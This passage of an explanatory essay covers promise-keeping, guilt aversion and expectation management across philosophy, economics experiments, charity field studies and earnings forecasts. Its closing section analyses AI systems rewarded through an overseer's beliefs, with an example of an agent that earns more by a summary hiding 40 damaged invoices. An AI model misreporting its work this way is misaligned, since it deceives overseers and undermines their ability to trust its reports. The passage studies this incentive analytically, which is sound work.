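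According to the encyclopedia, Albrecht (2018) suggests that a parent can accept a promise on a child's behalf, much as he might accept money for her. A baby could then receive a promise without expecting anything. But if her father is the one promising, he would be on both sides of the promise. If he can accept it for her, he may also seem able to release himself from it, unless he may act on her behalf only when it benefits her.

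### A breach that nobody discovers

A promisor can avoid disappointing even a living promisee who understands the promise if she keeps her breach secret. Suppose Harold remembers the promise, and his acquaintance would get $6 worth of enjoyment from telling the story. She minds his disappointment as much as losing $9, but only if he feels it. If there is a one in ten chance that he will hear about the dinner, her expected loss from telling the story is 90 cents, so she tells it. If she waits for a dinner in another city, where nobody knows him, her expected loss is zero. Harold feels no disappointment whether she keeps quiet or tells the story without his finding out. On a view that counts only felt disappointment, a concealed breach is therefore as good for him as a kept promise, and it leaves her $6 better off.

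An expectation theorist can count a promisee as disappointed even if he never finds out. The economists' formula for simple guilt does this by comparing what a person got with what he expected. Similarly, a philosopher could say that the acquaintance wrongs Harold by making his expectation false, since he still believes she is keeping his secret. This deals with concealment but not with forgetting, because after Harold falls off the ladder, he has no expectation about her silence for her to make false.

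The encyclopedia lists Jan Narveson and Peter Singer among the consequentialists who explained promises by the expectations they create, and refers to Narveson's discussions of the desert island in the 1960s. Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises — or none at all*, remarks that utilitarians have repeatedly answered the charge that they can't account for promises. He thinks that on their most plausible account, promises add to well-being by providing assurance that somebody will do something otherwise desirable.

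A utilitarian can accept that the hospital should get the dead man's money, and explain the contrary intuition as a product of ordinary life, where secrets tend to come out. This reply is more persuasive about the island than about Albert, because it would leave him free to have any affair he was certain he could hide. The utilitarian can also point to effects on the promisor. The survivor may have to lie about the money for years, and having broken one promise, he may find the next easier to break. These effects are real, but they vary from person to person, so a practised liar who is untroubled by lying would have less reason to keep his word than a nervous one.

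A more ambitious answer is to count what people want as well as what they feel. Harold wants nobody to hear the story, so telling it frustrates his wish even if he never finds out. The dead man's wish about his savings might count too, although, according to the encyclopedia, philosophers disagree about whether anyone can harm the dead. If these wishes count, the promisor has a reason to perform that she can't remove by hiding the breach or waiting for the promisee to die. But this doesn't explain what the promise added, since Frank had the same wish long before Emily promised him anything.

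## Laboratory promises: do people keep their word because others expect it?

A driver gains by lowering her passenger's expectations only if those expectations affect her willingness to come. Economists have looked for this effect in experiments with small sums of money, mostly by letting one student send another a promise and then counting how many promisors keep their word.

The experiments compare two accounts of why people keep their word. On the expectation-based account, a promisor would feel guilty about giving the promisee less than he expects, and her promise matters because it raises his expectations. On the commitment-based account, people dislike breaking their word, whatever the promisee expects.

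The expectation-based and commitment-based accounts make the same prediction about most ordinary promises, because a promise usually raises the promisee's expectations. Their predictions differ when his expectations later fall and the promisor knows it. The expectation-based account then predicts that she will be less likely to keep her promise, while the commitment-based account predicts that she will be just as likely to keep it. Someone with both motives would become less likely to keep her promise but might still do so.

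### Messages in a trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg ran their game with students in Santa Barbara. Player A can stay out, which gives each player $5, or go in. If A goes in, player B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. A then gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. So if A goes in and gets nothing, he can't tell whether B kept the $14 or rolled a one. In some treatments, B could first write A a message.

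When the Bs couldn't send messages, 20 of 45 chose to roll, compared with 28 of 42 when they could. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. In two more treatments, staying out paid each player $7. Across the two treatments with messages from B, 79 per cent of the Bs who had promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who had written something else or nothing.

Charness and Dufwenberg measured second-order beliefs by asking the As what share of Bs would roll, and paying the Bs for guessing the As' average answer. In every treatment, the Bs who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't. In the first treatment with messages from B, for example, the average guesses were 73 and 45 per cent. This fits the guilt formula, under which B gives up more to meet a higher expectation.

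The correlation might come from the false consensus effect instead, since a student who has decided to roll for some other reason may suppose that the As expect it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. Beliefs alone also don't easily explain the effect of promises. Bs who had promised to roll guessed only about eight percentage points higher than the other Bs (63 against 55 per cent), but they were 46 points more likely to roll. The guesses may understate how much a promise raised B's belief about what A expected, since they concerned the average A and not the one who had read B's message. But trustworthy people may also be more likely to make promises.

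Charness and Dufwenberg do offer evidence against a simple dislike of lying as the explanation. Among Bs with similar guesses, those who could write a message were no more likely to roll than those who could only receive one. But 18 of the 42 Bs who could write made no promise, so this comparison is a weak test of whether promisors feel bound by their word.

### Switching the promisee

To test the two accounts separately, an experimenter has to vary whether a person has made a promise to their partner independently of how much that partner expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, did this with 192 students in Jena. Pairs exchanged short messages before either student knew which of them would be the "dictator", the player who alone decides how much the other gets. The dictator then either kept €14 or took €10 and rolled the die, on the same terms as in Santa Barbara.

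Half of the dictators learned before choosing that they had a new recipient, and they could read the messages this recipient had exchanged with someone else. Recipients didn't know whether the computer had switched their partners, so a recipient who had received a promise expected as much from a stranger as from the person who had made it.

Dictators who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time when they faced their own promisee, but only 54 per cent of the time when they faced someone else's. They estimated the recipients' expectations at 0.80 and 0.76 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1, which isn't a significant difference. When the new recipient had received no promise, they estimated his expectation at only 0.62, yet they still rolled 52 per cent of the time. An expectation that someone else had created seems to have made almost no difference to whether they rolled. Vanberg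 concludes that people have a preference for keeping promises as such.

His results are good evidence against a general aversion to disappointing people, although the statistical tests compare averages from only six sessions. They are much weaker evidence against the philosophers' expectation theories. Under Principle F, the driver owes the passenger a lift because *she* led him to expect one. Under F, she owes nothing to a man across the street who is waiting for somebody else's car, however sure he is that it will come. F therefore fits the Jena results as well as the commitment-based account does.

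Guilt might be similarly selective. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, suggest that a promisor may feel responsible for the promisee's expectations because she thinks her own promise caused them. Heintz, Celse and colleagues (2015), in *Facing expectations*, compare the switched dictators to bystanders at an accident. The victim expects help, but no onlooker thinks he in particular should provide it.

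Vanberg's result also depends on the kind of promise. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, used his switch in the Santa Barbara game with 226 students in Rome. Only B could send a message, and only one. Promisors rolled 74 per cent of the time for their own promisee and 70 per cent of the time for somebody else's, not a significant difference. The figure was 59 per cent for a person who had received no promise. These results support the expectation-based account, not the commitment-based one.

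Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the students in Jena had in effect made an agreement. The students wrote back and forth before knowing who would have the money, so each could offer to roll if the other would. People's preference for honouring such agreements may differ from their preference for keeping one-sided promises. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data, and cultural differences between the two groups of students may also have contributed.

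Reliance might also explain some of the difference. In Rome, every A whom a B met had given up a safe payment by going in, whereas the recipients in Jena had nothing to give up. Even the 59 per cent figure is ambiguous, because the recipients who had received no promise also expected less. In *Guilt Aversion*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022) criticise a similar test of Vanberg's for changing both the promise and the expectation at once.

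A promise that never arrives seems a clearer test, because it can't raise anyone's expectations. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, ran the Santa Barbara game in euros with 216 students in Tilburg and replaced half of B's messages with a blank sheet. Both players knew when a message had been replaced.

| | B had written a promise | B had written no promise |
|---|---|---|
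| Message delivered | 59% rolled | 45% rolled |
| Message not delivered | 39% rolled | 11% rolled |

When the message didn't arrive, Bs who had written a promise were more likely to roll than other Bs, although they didn't think the As expected more of them. Ismayilov and Potters took this as evidence that breaking one's word is unpleasant in itself. But under most of the theories discussed so far, a promise that nobody receives doesn't bind, so these Bs had no promise to break. The sort of person who writes a promise might be more likely to roll anyway. According to Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Ismayilov and Potters themselves argued in a 2016 paper that promises don't make people trustworthy, and that one type of person is more likely to send them.

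Delivering B's message made promisors more likely to roll, but it had at least as large an effect on Bs who had promised nothing. This makes it hard to attribute the effect to expectations raised by promises. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that Bs may have felt closer to someone holding a sheet of paper that B had written on.

### Telling people what others expect

An experimenter can tell people what others expect of them instead of inferring what they think others expect. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) reports three experiments that did this. In Stockholm, 84 recipients guessed how much dictators would give on average out of 120 kronor, with a prize for the best guess. Each dictator saw her recipient's guess before deciding how much to give. The recipients didn't know the dictators would see their guesses,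 so they had no reason to exaggerate.

The recipients guessed 32 per cent on average, and the dictators gave 24 per cent. The correlation between a recipient's guess and what he received was −0.075, which is practically zero. In a second experiment, in Bergen, one player could send another 50 kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five, and the second player decided how much to return. A third experiment used nearly the same game as in Santa Barbara. The correlations were close to zero in these two experiments too, and Ellingsen and colleagues think false consensus may explain the earlier findings.

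None of these recipients had received a promise, so the experiments can't show what a promisor would do. They might not be a fair test of guilt either. Heintz and colleagues point out that the Stockholm recipients were guessing what people give on average, not what their own dictator would give. A guess also needn't express a hope. If I predict that you will get up before eight but don't care whether you do, my prediction gives you no reason to set an alarm. Heintz and colleagues also describe a trust experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales that had a different result. People in that experiment returned less money after learning that the other player expected little.

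In their own experiment, Heintz and colleagues asked each dictator how much she would give for each of several amounts the other person might expect. A significant portion of the dictators adjusted their gifts to what the other person expected, as long as the expectation expressed a reasonable hope, but disregarded expectations that were unjustifiably high.

A promise can make an expectation reasonable. A passenger whose driver has promised him a lift home can reasonably expect to get home, but not to stop at three shops on the way. If people feel guilty only about disappointing reasonable expectations, a reluctant driver can avoid guilt by persuading herself either that the passenger expects nothing or that he expects too much.

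### When the expectation falls after the promise

Ederer and Stremitzer designed an experiment in which the promise stays the same while the expectation falls. The 280 participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A dictator first wrote a message to a recipient, who could stay in or opt out. Opting out left each of them with $2. A random device then determined whether the dictator could give anything. A reliable device allowed it with probability 5/6 and an unreliable one with probability 1/6. Both players learned which device they had, but only the dictator learned immediately whether she could give.

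A dictator who was able to give could choose among five options, ranging from keeping $14 and giving nothing to keeping $10 and giving $12. With the unreliable device, she knew the recipient expected very little, although she had made the same promise and could keep it just as easily. Similarly, a passenger who hears that his driver's battery is probably dead might stop counting on the lift, even though the car then starts.

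Dictators who had made a promise thought that recipients expected $7.18 on average with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. They gave $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference in gifts is statistically significant, so expectations affected promise-keeping, but a $5.90 fall in what dictators thought recipients expected reduced the gift by only 60 cents. Among dictators who had made no promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose that people feel guilty about disappointing an expectation only if their own promise supports it.

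The 60-cent difference is evidence about whether guilt depends on what the recipient expected when the promise was made or on what the recipient expected later. When a dictator made her promise, neither player knew which device they would get, so the recipient's expectation at that time was the same in both cases. A dictator whose guilt depended only on that earlier expectation would have given the same amount with either device. Some dictators evidently responded to the later expectation. But the later expectation can't explain why dictators still gave $6.48 to recipients they thought expected $1.28. Part of that giving must have been generosity, since even dictators who had promised nothing gave about $4.56.

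People also varied widely around the average. Ederer and Stremitzer estimated sensitivity to guilt for each of 104 dictators they observed both with and without a promise. Just under half showed none, while about a quarter were so sensitive that they gave roughly what they thought the recipient expected. These estimates depend on the mathematical form the researchers chose for guilt and altruism.

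Each dictator made her decisions for the two devices together, which may have encouraged her to give different answers. Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge this, but cite similar results from an experiment that gave the two devices to different people. More seriously, the device mainly changed how much money the recipient expected, and gave him little reason to doubt the dictator's word. The passenger who hears about the battery may still be certain that the driver will come if the car starts, and she could feel just as guilty about staying home if it does.

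Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, changed the recipients' confidence more directly. They ran Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, with payoffs half as large. After exchanging messages, the students learned whether the computer would switch a quarter or three quarters of the recipients. When a switch was likely, recipients had reason to worry that someone other than the person who had made them a promise would decide.

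Varying the likelihood of a switch changed recipients' confidence as intended. Recipients who had received a promise put their confidence at 0.74 when a switch was unlikely and 0.55 when it was likely. Promisors estimated that confidence at 0.80 and 0.66. If promisors had acted on these estimates, those who still faced their own promisee should have rolled less often when a switch had been likely. They rolled 58 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when a switch had been unlikely. The difference isn't significant, and its direction is the opposite of what the expectation-based account predicts.

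The 58 per cent figure comes from only 72 decisions. Even if the decisions had been independent, the data would be compatible with a fall of about 6 points. In Los Angeles, the promisors' gifts fell by 5 per cent of the full amount. The two experiments may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

The 2022 paper repeated the Rome design with 1,536 dictator decisions and recorded whether the dictators were men or women. Among men and women combined, promisors who faced their own promisee rolled a little over 52 per cent of the time when a switch had been unlikely and about 58 per cent when it had been likely. This is nearly the same pattern as before, so it seems unlikely that expectations have a large effect on whether people keep their own promises, at least in this game.

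The results are much less consistent when dictators are paired with somebody else's promisee. The table shows how often dictators who had made a promise rolled in the four experiments with switching. In the 2018 and 2022 experiments, recipients had higher expectations when the computer switched only a quarter of them.

| Experiment | Share of recipients switched | Rolled for own promisee | Rolled for somebody else's promisee |
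|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg | Half | 73% | 54% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018 | A quarter | 51% | 47% |
| | Three quarters | 58% | 28% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2021 | Half | 74% | 70% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2022, women | A quarter | 52% | 33% |
| | Three quarters | 56% | 35% |
| 2022, men | A quarter | 53% | 50% |
| | Three quarters | 60% | 27% |

In 2018 the dictators responded to expectations only when they faced someone else's promisee, and in 2022 only the men did. This may be because a dictator facing her own promisee already has sufficient reason to roll, while one facing someone else's has little to consider besides what he expects. But the experimenters didn't measure what these dictators thought their new recipients expected. They assumed it varied with the chance of a switch, as it had for the original recipients.

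Di Bartolomeo and colleagues conclude that men are more averse to guilt than women and suggest an evolutionary explanation involving pregnancy, although they say their experiment can't distinguish it from others. Among dictators who had made no promise, the pattern was reversed, and the women responded to a higher expectation (43 against 24 per cent) while the men did not. The smallest group made only 17 decisions, so neither pattern is secure evidence about men and women in general.

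### Fairness and reciprocity

People may also be trustworthy for reasons other than guilt. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested guilt against inequity aversion, a dislike of being worse off than others. According to the study's *Management Summary*, 128 participants played a game in which the first player could trust the second, who could then share the proceeds. When the first player had more at stake, the proportion of second players who cooperated fell from 44 to 20 per cent, and the proportion of first players who trusted them from 34 to 14 per cent.

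The second players' estimates of what the first players expected fell too, from 0.35 to 0.20. Beliefs and cooperation thus fell together, as guilt aversion seems to predict. But Stringhi derived predictions that don't rely directly on measured beliefs, and here the two motives lead to opposite predictions. Intuitively, a person who trusts despite having more to lose reveals a higher expectation, which ought to make a guilt-averse partner more cooperative. Cooperation fell instead, as inequity aversion predicted.

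This result weakens the case for guilt as a general explanation of trustworthy behaviour, but fairness alone can't explain why promises work. As Charness and Dufwenberg point out, a message doesn't change how each choice divides the money, so someone who cares only about the division should make the same choice with or without a message.

Reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, can work against guilt. If B promises to roll and A believes it, A expects to profit by going in, so going in looks less generous and B has less to repay. On this reasoning, a higher expectation makes B less willing to roll. A correlation near zero, like those Ellingsen found, could therefore occur because some people are more willing to roll when more is expected of them, out of guilt, while others are less willing. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences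 in a Trust Game*, allow the same person to have both motives and use a questionnaire to estimate them.

### Who moves the expectation

In every experiment that lowered a promisee's expectation after the promise, a computer lowered it. A driver who promised a ride might take advantage of a dead battery but be unwilling to make one up. She might feel guilty about lying, and if she phoned with an honest warning, she would have to listen to the passenger's reaction. Evidence that promisors are less likely to keep their word when expectations fall shows that they could gain by lowering those expectations, but not that they would do so.

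The results from Los Angeles give some idea of how much a promisor could gain by lowering the recipient's expectations. Each dollar that a dictator gave cost her about 33 cents, so the average promisor kept only 20 cents more when the recipient seemed to expect $5.90 less. She may also have benefited from feeling less guilty. But the incentive would be much stronger for the most guilt-averse quarter of the dictators, who gave roughly what they thought the recipient expected. A promisee could also depend most on these people if nobody could change his expectations.

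The participants were strangers who made anonymous decisions over less than $15, and Ederer and Stremitzer think expectations may matter more between people who know each other well. The promisees also could not release the promisor or make other plans after a warning.

The timing of the messages is also a limitation. In the trust games, B writes before A decides whether to go in, when B wants A to expect a lot. Once A is in, a guilt-averse B would be better off if A expected little, but B can no longer write. Before A decided, B could have made a conditional promise, which is the honest way to keep expectations low. Ederer and Stremitzer let their dictators write almost anything, but none of the dictators made a conditional promise.

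## Paying to avoid or change expectations: dictator games and company forecasts

In the experiments on promises, a computer lowered the promisee's expectation. In other studies, people dealt with expectations themselves, by paying to stop one from arising, making a letdown look worse, or talking a forecast down. Nobody in these studies had made a promise, so they are only indirect evidence about promisors. But they do show how far people will go to avoid an expectation they would otherwise feel they had to meet.

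### A dollar to keep someone from knowing

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave players in a dictator game a way out. Forty dictators at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to split $10 with an anonymous receiver in the same room. The receivers thought they had only come to fill in surveys. Before telling the receivers anything, the experimenters offered each dictator a new choice. She could let her division stand, and the receiver would read her instructions and learn what she had done, even if she had given him nothing. Or she could take $9, and he would get nothing and never hear about the game.

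A dictator who cares only about money should turn down the $9, because she can keep all $10. One who also cares about the receiver should too, because she can keep $9 and give him the other dollar. Yet 11 of the 40 (28 per cent) took the $9. When Dana and colleagues repeated the experiment, 9 of 21 (43 per cent) did. Across the two studies, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something took the $9.

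They had already decided how much to give before they heard about the exit, so they weren't leaving to avoid a difficult decision. But they might have wanted to escape responsibility for the receiver, or have assumed from the offer of an exit that the experimenters wanted people to use it. Dana and colleagues therefore gave another 24 dictators a private version of the game, in which the receiver would never learn about the game whatever the dictator did. Any gift would reach him with a note thanking him for his time, and he would take it for part of his pay. Both reasons for leaving still applied, but only one of the 24 dictators (4 per cent) left. The groups were small, but the difference between 43 and 4 per cent is too large to put down to chance.

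Dana and colleagues explain the exits with a version of the economists' guilt formula. Suppose a dictator thinks that the receiver will expect $5 once he hears about the game. If her sensitivity to guilt is 0.5, she would keep the $10 but feel guilt worth $2.50. Staying is then worth $7.50 to her, so she would rather leave with $9. If her sensitivity is 2, she would hand over $5 and keep $5, so leaving makes her $4 better off. Only a dictator whose sensitivity is below 0.2 does better by staying.

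On this account, the people who give most because of guilt also gain most by leaving. Dana and colleagues cite a 1973 telephone experiment with a similar result. A caller whose voice suggested that he was African American told white Americans that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to ring for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard his request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

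The formula can't fully explain the dictators' choices. It implies that everyone who gives only to meet an expectation should take the $9, but 26 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give stayed in the game. They may have cared about the receiver, or disliked going back on a decision.

The dictator and the driver who telephones her passenger at five both pay a dollar, but the dictator pays before anyone is counting on her. The receiver loses a gift without having made plans around it, while the passenger has been expecting his lift since noon.

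### Naming a price

With a fixed exit payment of $9, an experimenter learns only whether a dictator would give up a dollar to leave the game. Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) measured how much each person would give up in *Is generosity involuntary?*. According to Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant (2012), in *Do people avoid opportunities to donate?*, that experiment used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a standard way of getting people to reveal the lowest price they would accept. Each participant states the smallest payment for which she would leave, and chance then determines the actual offer. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she takes it and leaves. Otherwise, she plays the game. Her figure doesn't affect the size of the offer, so she can't gain by misstating it.

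The average price was 82 per cent of the money in the game, so people would on average have given up 18 per cent to avoid playing. Only 36 per cent named a price that fits either selfishness or a concern for how the money is divided. By Dana and colleagues' reasoning, the rest must have been willing to leave for less than the full sum.

That doesn't mean people in this experiment were twice as eager to leave as those in the earlier game, where about a third took the $9. Someone willing to give up 2 per cent of the money but not 10 per cent counts as a leaver here but would have stayed in the earlier game. Participants who misunderstood the procedure may also have named too low a price. But Knutsson and colleagues report that between 33 and 41 per cent left in a similar game to Dana's by Lazear and others, so the basic result doesn't depend on one group of students.

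### Being expected to give, or being seen not to

When a dictator exits, the receiver expects nothing, so she can't let him down, and he doesn't know that she had any money, so he can't think badly of her. Dana and colleagues write about both motives for exiting, sometimes as if they were the same. They differ, because a driver who minds only being blamed can leave her passenger's expectation alone and make up a closed road as an excuse.

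Ellingsen and colleagues distinguish guilt from a wish for "social esteem", and they list the exit experiment among the evidence about esteem. In their Stockholm experiment, dictators gave no more to recipients who expected more, but all of those recipients knew about the money. The two experiments are compatible if dictators are bothered by the recipient knowing about the money, and not by how much the recipient hopes to get.

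Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, changed what the other player could find out. Their participants decided whether to repay another player's trust, and more of them chose not to when the experiment obscured the betrayal, although the amounts of money were the same. These participants were concealing a letdown, whereas Dana's dictators were preventing an expectation. If concealment alone makes people less trustworthy, some of Dana's dictators may also have exited to hide.

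The difference matters a great deal for a promisor. The passenger already knows he was promised a lift, so a driver who cares what he thinks of her gains little by lowering his confidence that she will come from 0.9 to 0.5, and much more by giving a good excuse.

### Not answering the door

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, studied avoidance outside the laboratory. In 2008 they sent collectors to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some collected for a well-regarded local children's hospital and others for an out-of-state hurricane research centre that most householders had never heard of. One group had no warning. A second found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, usually giving the hour of the visit. A third found a similar flyer with a box to tick if they did not want a visit.

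People who enjoy giving should try to be home. Without a flyer, about 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by about a quarter, counting households that ticked the box as not opening the door. The plain flyer did not change the number of givers. The box reduced the number by 28 per cent for the hospital and about 40 per cent for the research centre, from baselines of 7 and 5 per cent of households respectively. Nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less.

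The result for the hospital is less secure than it looks from these percentages. In the raw figures, slightly more households gave to it when the flyer had a box (7.9 against 6.8 per cent). The fall appears only after DellaVigna and colleagues adjust for differences between collectors, days and streets. They had to adjust because they didn't run every version of the flyer throughout the campaign. The fall is statistically significant for the two charities together, but not for the hospital alone.

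DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing a collector in person felt as bad as losing about $3.80 if she came for the hospital and $1.40 if she came for the research centre. They also estimate that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. Both estimates depend on a mathematical model of why people open their doors, which they calibrated partly by offering other households up to $10 to answer a survey.

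People may have other reasons to avoid a collector. The flyer probably didn't make the charity look second-rate, since large gifts should then have fallen too, and they didn't. Some people might be happy to give but dislike talking to strangers at the door. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that such people could have given by post or online, and only one household did. This reply is weaker for small gifts, since someone who would gladly give $5 at the door may not bother to post it.

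About one household in ten ticked the box. This was the closest anyone came to the driver's honest phone call, because these householders were telling the collector not to expect anything. They didn't mind her knowing that they wanted to avoid her, as long as they didn't have to tell her in person. A promisor who finds it painful to let somebody down in person might similarly prefer to send a text message.

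Knutsson and colleagues describe a related experiment by Andreoni and others, who put charity collectors at some exits of a supermarket. Shoppers took longer routes to avoid them, but those the collectors asked were more likely to give.

Knutsson and colleagues' own study has no collector. Swedish shoppers pay a deposit on cans and bottles and get it back from a machine at the grocery store. In 2006, one of the country's largest chains began installing machines with an extra button that gave the deposit to charity. A store got a new machine when its old one broke or was no longer worth maintaining. The researchers compared the value of returns at more than 180 stores with the same month a year earlier. The value dropped in the month the new machine arrived and was lower still some months later.

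Some of these shoppers may have disliked the new machines for other reasons, although Knutsson and colleagues say that the machines otherwise worked much as before. If people were avoiding the button, it is unclear whose expectation they were avoiding. The charities couldn't know who had pressed it. Shoppers may have worried about the people behind them in the queue, or may just have disliked being reminded that they could give, so avoiding an opportunity to be generous doesn't by itself show that somebody else's belief is the cause. Dana's private game remains the better evidence on that point because it left the dictator's opportunity to give intact and changed only what the receiver would know.

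### Making a letdown feel worse

The person who stands to lose can also try to influence the other's guilt. A 2011 experiment at the University of Arizona with 444 students tested whether people do this and whether it works. In the main game, the first player could take $6 and leave the second with $2, or trust the second player to decide. The second player could then be kind, giving the first player $10 and keeping $4, or be selfish, taking $6 and leaving the first player with an equal chance of $6 or nothing.

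After trusting, the first player usually learned which of these it would be. He could then show this to the second player before she decided, but he couldn't lie to her. In another version of the game, the first player had no safe payment to take, so the second player had no act of trust to repay.

The bad news was effective. These are the results for the two versions together:

| What the second player saw | Chose the kind option |
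|---|---|
| A selfish choice would leave him with nothing | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| No information | 7 of 61 (11%) |
| A selfish choice would leave him with $6 | 2 of 33 (6%) |

Among first players who learned that they might end up with nothing, 70 per cent showed this information to the second player. So did 60 per cent of those who learned that they would get at least $6, although doing so weakened their case. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the experiment found little sign that first players in general were trying to make second players feel guilty.

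The sums of money explain part of this. At the rates in the table, a first player facing a possible zero could expect about $4 if he showed it and $1.15 if he didn't, so keeping quiet cost him almost $3. A first player sure of at least $6 would gain only about 20 cents on average by hiding it, so his openness is weak evidence of whether he would manipulate somebody for a larger reward. It is harder to explain why some players with bad news kept quiet. In a questionnaire afterwards, they tended not to think that showing it would have made the second player feel any guiltier, so they may have underestimated the effect.

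In the formula for simple guilt, showing the bad news lowers what he will get if the other player lets him down, but doesn't raise the expectation. A passenger does the same when he truthfully tells the driver that the last bus has gone. If he tells her that he never doubted she would come, he is trying to raise the expectation instead. The Arizona experiment didn't test that.

The second players may not have felt guilt at all. By giving up $2, a second player could raise the first player's payment by $10 if he would otherwise get nothing, but by only $4 if he would otherwise get $6. Someone who wanted to do the most good with her $2, or to help whoever was worse off, would also have been more willing to give it up after learning that he would otherwise get nothing. Second players said afterwards that a selfish choice would make them feel guiltier if they knew it left the other with nothing,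 but they had no money at stake when they answered.

### Talking a forecast down

Before a public company announces its earnings, analysts at brokerage firms publish their expectations as forecasts, and investors compare the result with them. Suppose analysts begin the quarter by forecasting $1.05 a share, while the finance director expects $1.00. Over the following weeks she hints that their forecast is too high, and they lower it to $0.98. When the company announces $1.00, it beats the forecast by 2 cents, although it would have missed the original one by 5.

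The hints help her only because investors compare the result with the latest forecast. Similarly, the driver's call helps only if her guilt depends on the passenger's latest expectation. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) argue in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* that the stock market seems to reward companies for beating the last forecast, however they managed it.

Managers have a personal reason to want this reward just after an announcement. Richardson and colleagues cite figures showing that by 1997, 80 per cent of companies had periods in which insiders could not trade, typically before earnings announcements. Insiders therefore tend to sell soon after an announcement. Stock options had grown to nearly half of chief executives' pay by 1994, and a rule change in 1991 let executives exercise their options and sell the shares at once. Companies also often issue new shares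 in the weeks after an announcement, and a high share price raises more money.

Richardson and colleagues examined forecasts from 1984 to 2001. Analysts' early forecasts were too high on average, and they came down as the announcement approached. In the 1980s they remained too high, but by the mid-to-late 1990s the typical final forecast was below what the company reported. The chance of a final forecast that was too low was 66 per cent at companies whose insiders were net sellers after the announcement, compared with 54 per cent at other companies. The chance that forecasts would start the quarter too high and end it too low was also higher at companies with net insider selling, at 27 per cent compared with 21 per cent.

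So most companies had beatable forecasts even when their insiders weren't selling, and the wish to sell can explain only a modest part of the pattern. A 2002 study by Dawn Matsumoto had examined which kinds of companies guide forecasts, and Richardson and colleagues wanted to add what the managers themselves stood to gain.

They could not observe what managers intended or what they told analysts, so several other explanations are possible. Analysts may start out too optimistic and correct themselves as news comes in. That would explain why forecasts fall, but honest correction should not bring them below the result. Analysts may also lower their final forecasts without any hint from the company, to stay on good terms with its managers. Causation may also run the other way, with managers selling shares because the company did unexpectedly well and the price rose. A company can also beat a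 forecast through accounting choices that raise the reported figure.

Richardson and colleagues think no rival explanation covers all their results. But other accounting researchers compared companies that just met their forecasts with companies that just missed. They found signs of downward guidance, though they did not find more of it when managers were selling shares. So the evidence that companies guide forecasts down is stronger than the evidence that managers do it to sell their own shares at a better price.

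The practice seems to have continued despite attempts to reform financial reporting. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, fewer companies beat their forecasts by a cent or less, and managers relied less on accounting choices to beat them, but they guided expectations down more. Accounting researchers writing since 2020 still describe the walk-down and treat its cause as an open question.

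### What a promise would change

None of these dictators, householders or managers had promised anything to the people whose expectations they avoided or changed. A promisor can't copy the dictators, because her promisee knows about the promise from the start. She could have prevented his expectation only by not promising, or by promising less. A householder who ticks a box before the collector arrives disappoints no one who had reason to count on him. A promisor whose promisee is already counting on her has to lower an expectation she created, and she may have to listen while he objects.

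Only the company studies are about lowering an expectation that somebody already holds. We can learn little about guilt from them, because the finance director wants a higher share price and would want it just as much if she felt nothing for the investors. She also only has to hint to a few analysts, not telephone each shareholder.

A promise could make people more or less willing to pay to avoid or lower someone's expectations. It usually raises the other person's expectations, so a promisor who feels guilty about disappointing him has more guilt to avoid than a dictator paired with a stranger. But many laboratory promisors kept their word even when they thought the promisee expected very little, and someone who would pay a dollar to avoid a stranger's expectations might refuse to lower those of a person she had made a promise to. An experimenter could test this by letting promisors pay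 a dollar, after promising, to tell the promisee to expect nothing, and letting a comparison group pay the same dollar for a message that never arrives. If promisors bought only the message that arrived, and then kept the money, they would be doing what the driver does at five o'clock.

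## AI systems rewarded through an overseer's beliefs

A company that trains an AI system usually can't check everything the system does, just as the passenger can't see whether his driver has set out. The company therefore relies on an overseer, a person or an automatic process that examines the system's work and rates it. In reinforcement learning, the company turns these ratings into a numerical reward and adjusts the system so that well-rated behaviour becomes more common. When the overseer is a person, the reward depends on her beliefs, which the system can influence through its actions and reports.

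Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to convert 100 old invoices to a new format. Forty of the files are damaged, so the agent converts only 60. The office manager reads nothing but the agent's summary. Let E be the number of conversions she expected beforehand, and B the number she believes in after reading the summary. The firm could reward the agent in either of two ways:

reward for approval = B

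reward for beating expectations = B − E

Under the first rule, an honest summary earns the agent 60 and a summary that leaves out the damaged files earns it 100. The agent gains by raising the manager's belief that it has performed, whereas the driver gains by lowering her passenger's belief that she will perform, because her guilt grows with the gap between what he expects and what he gets.

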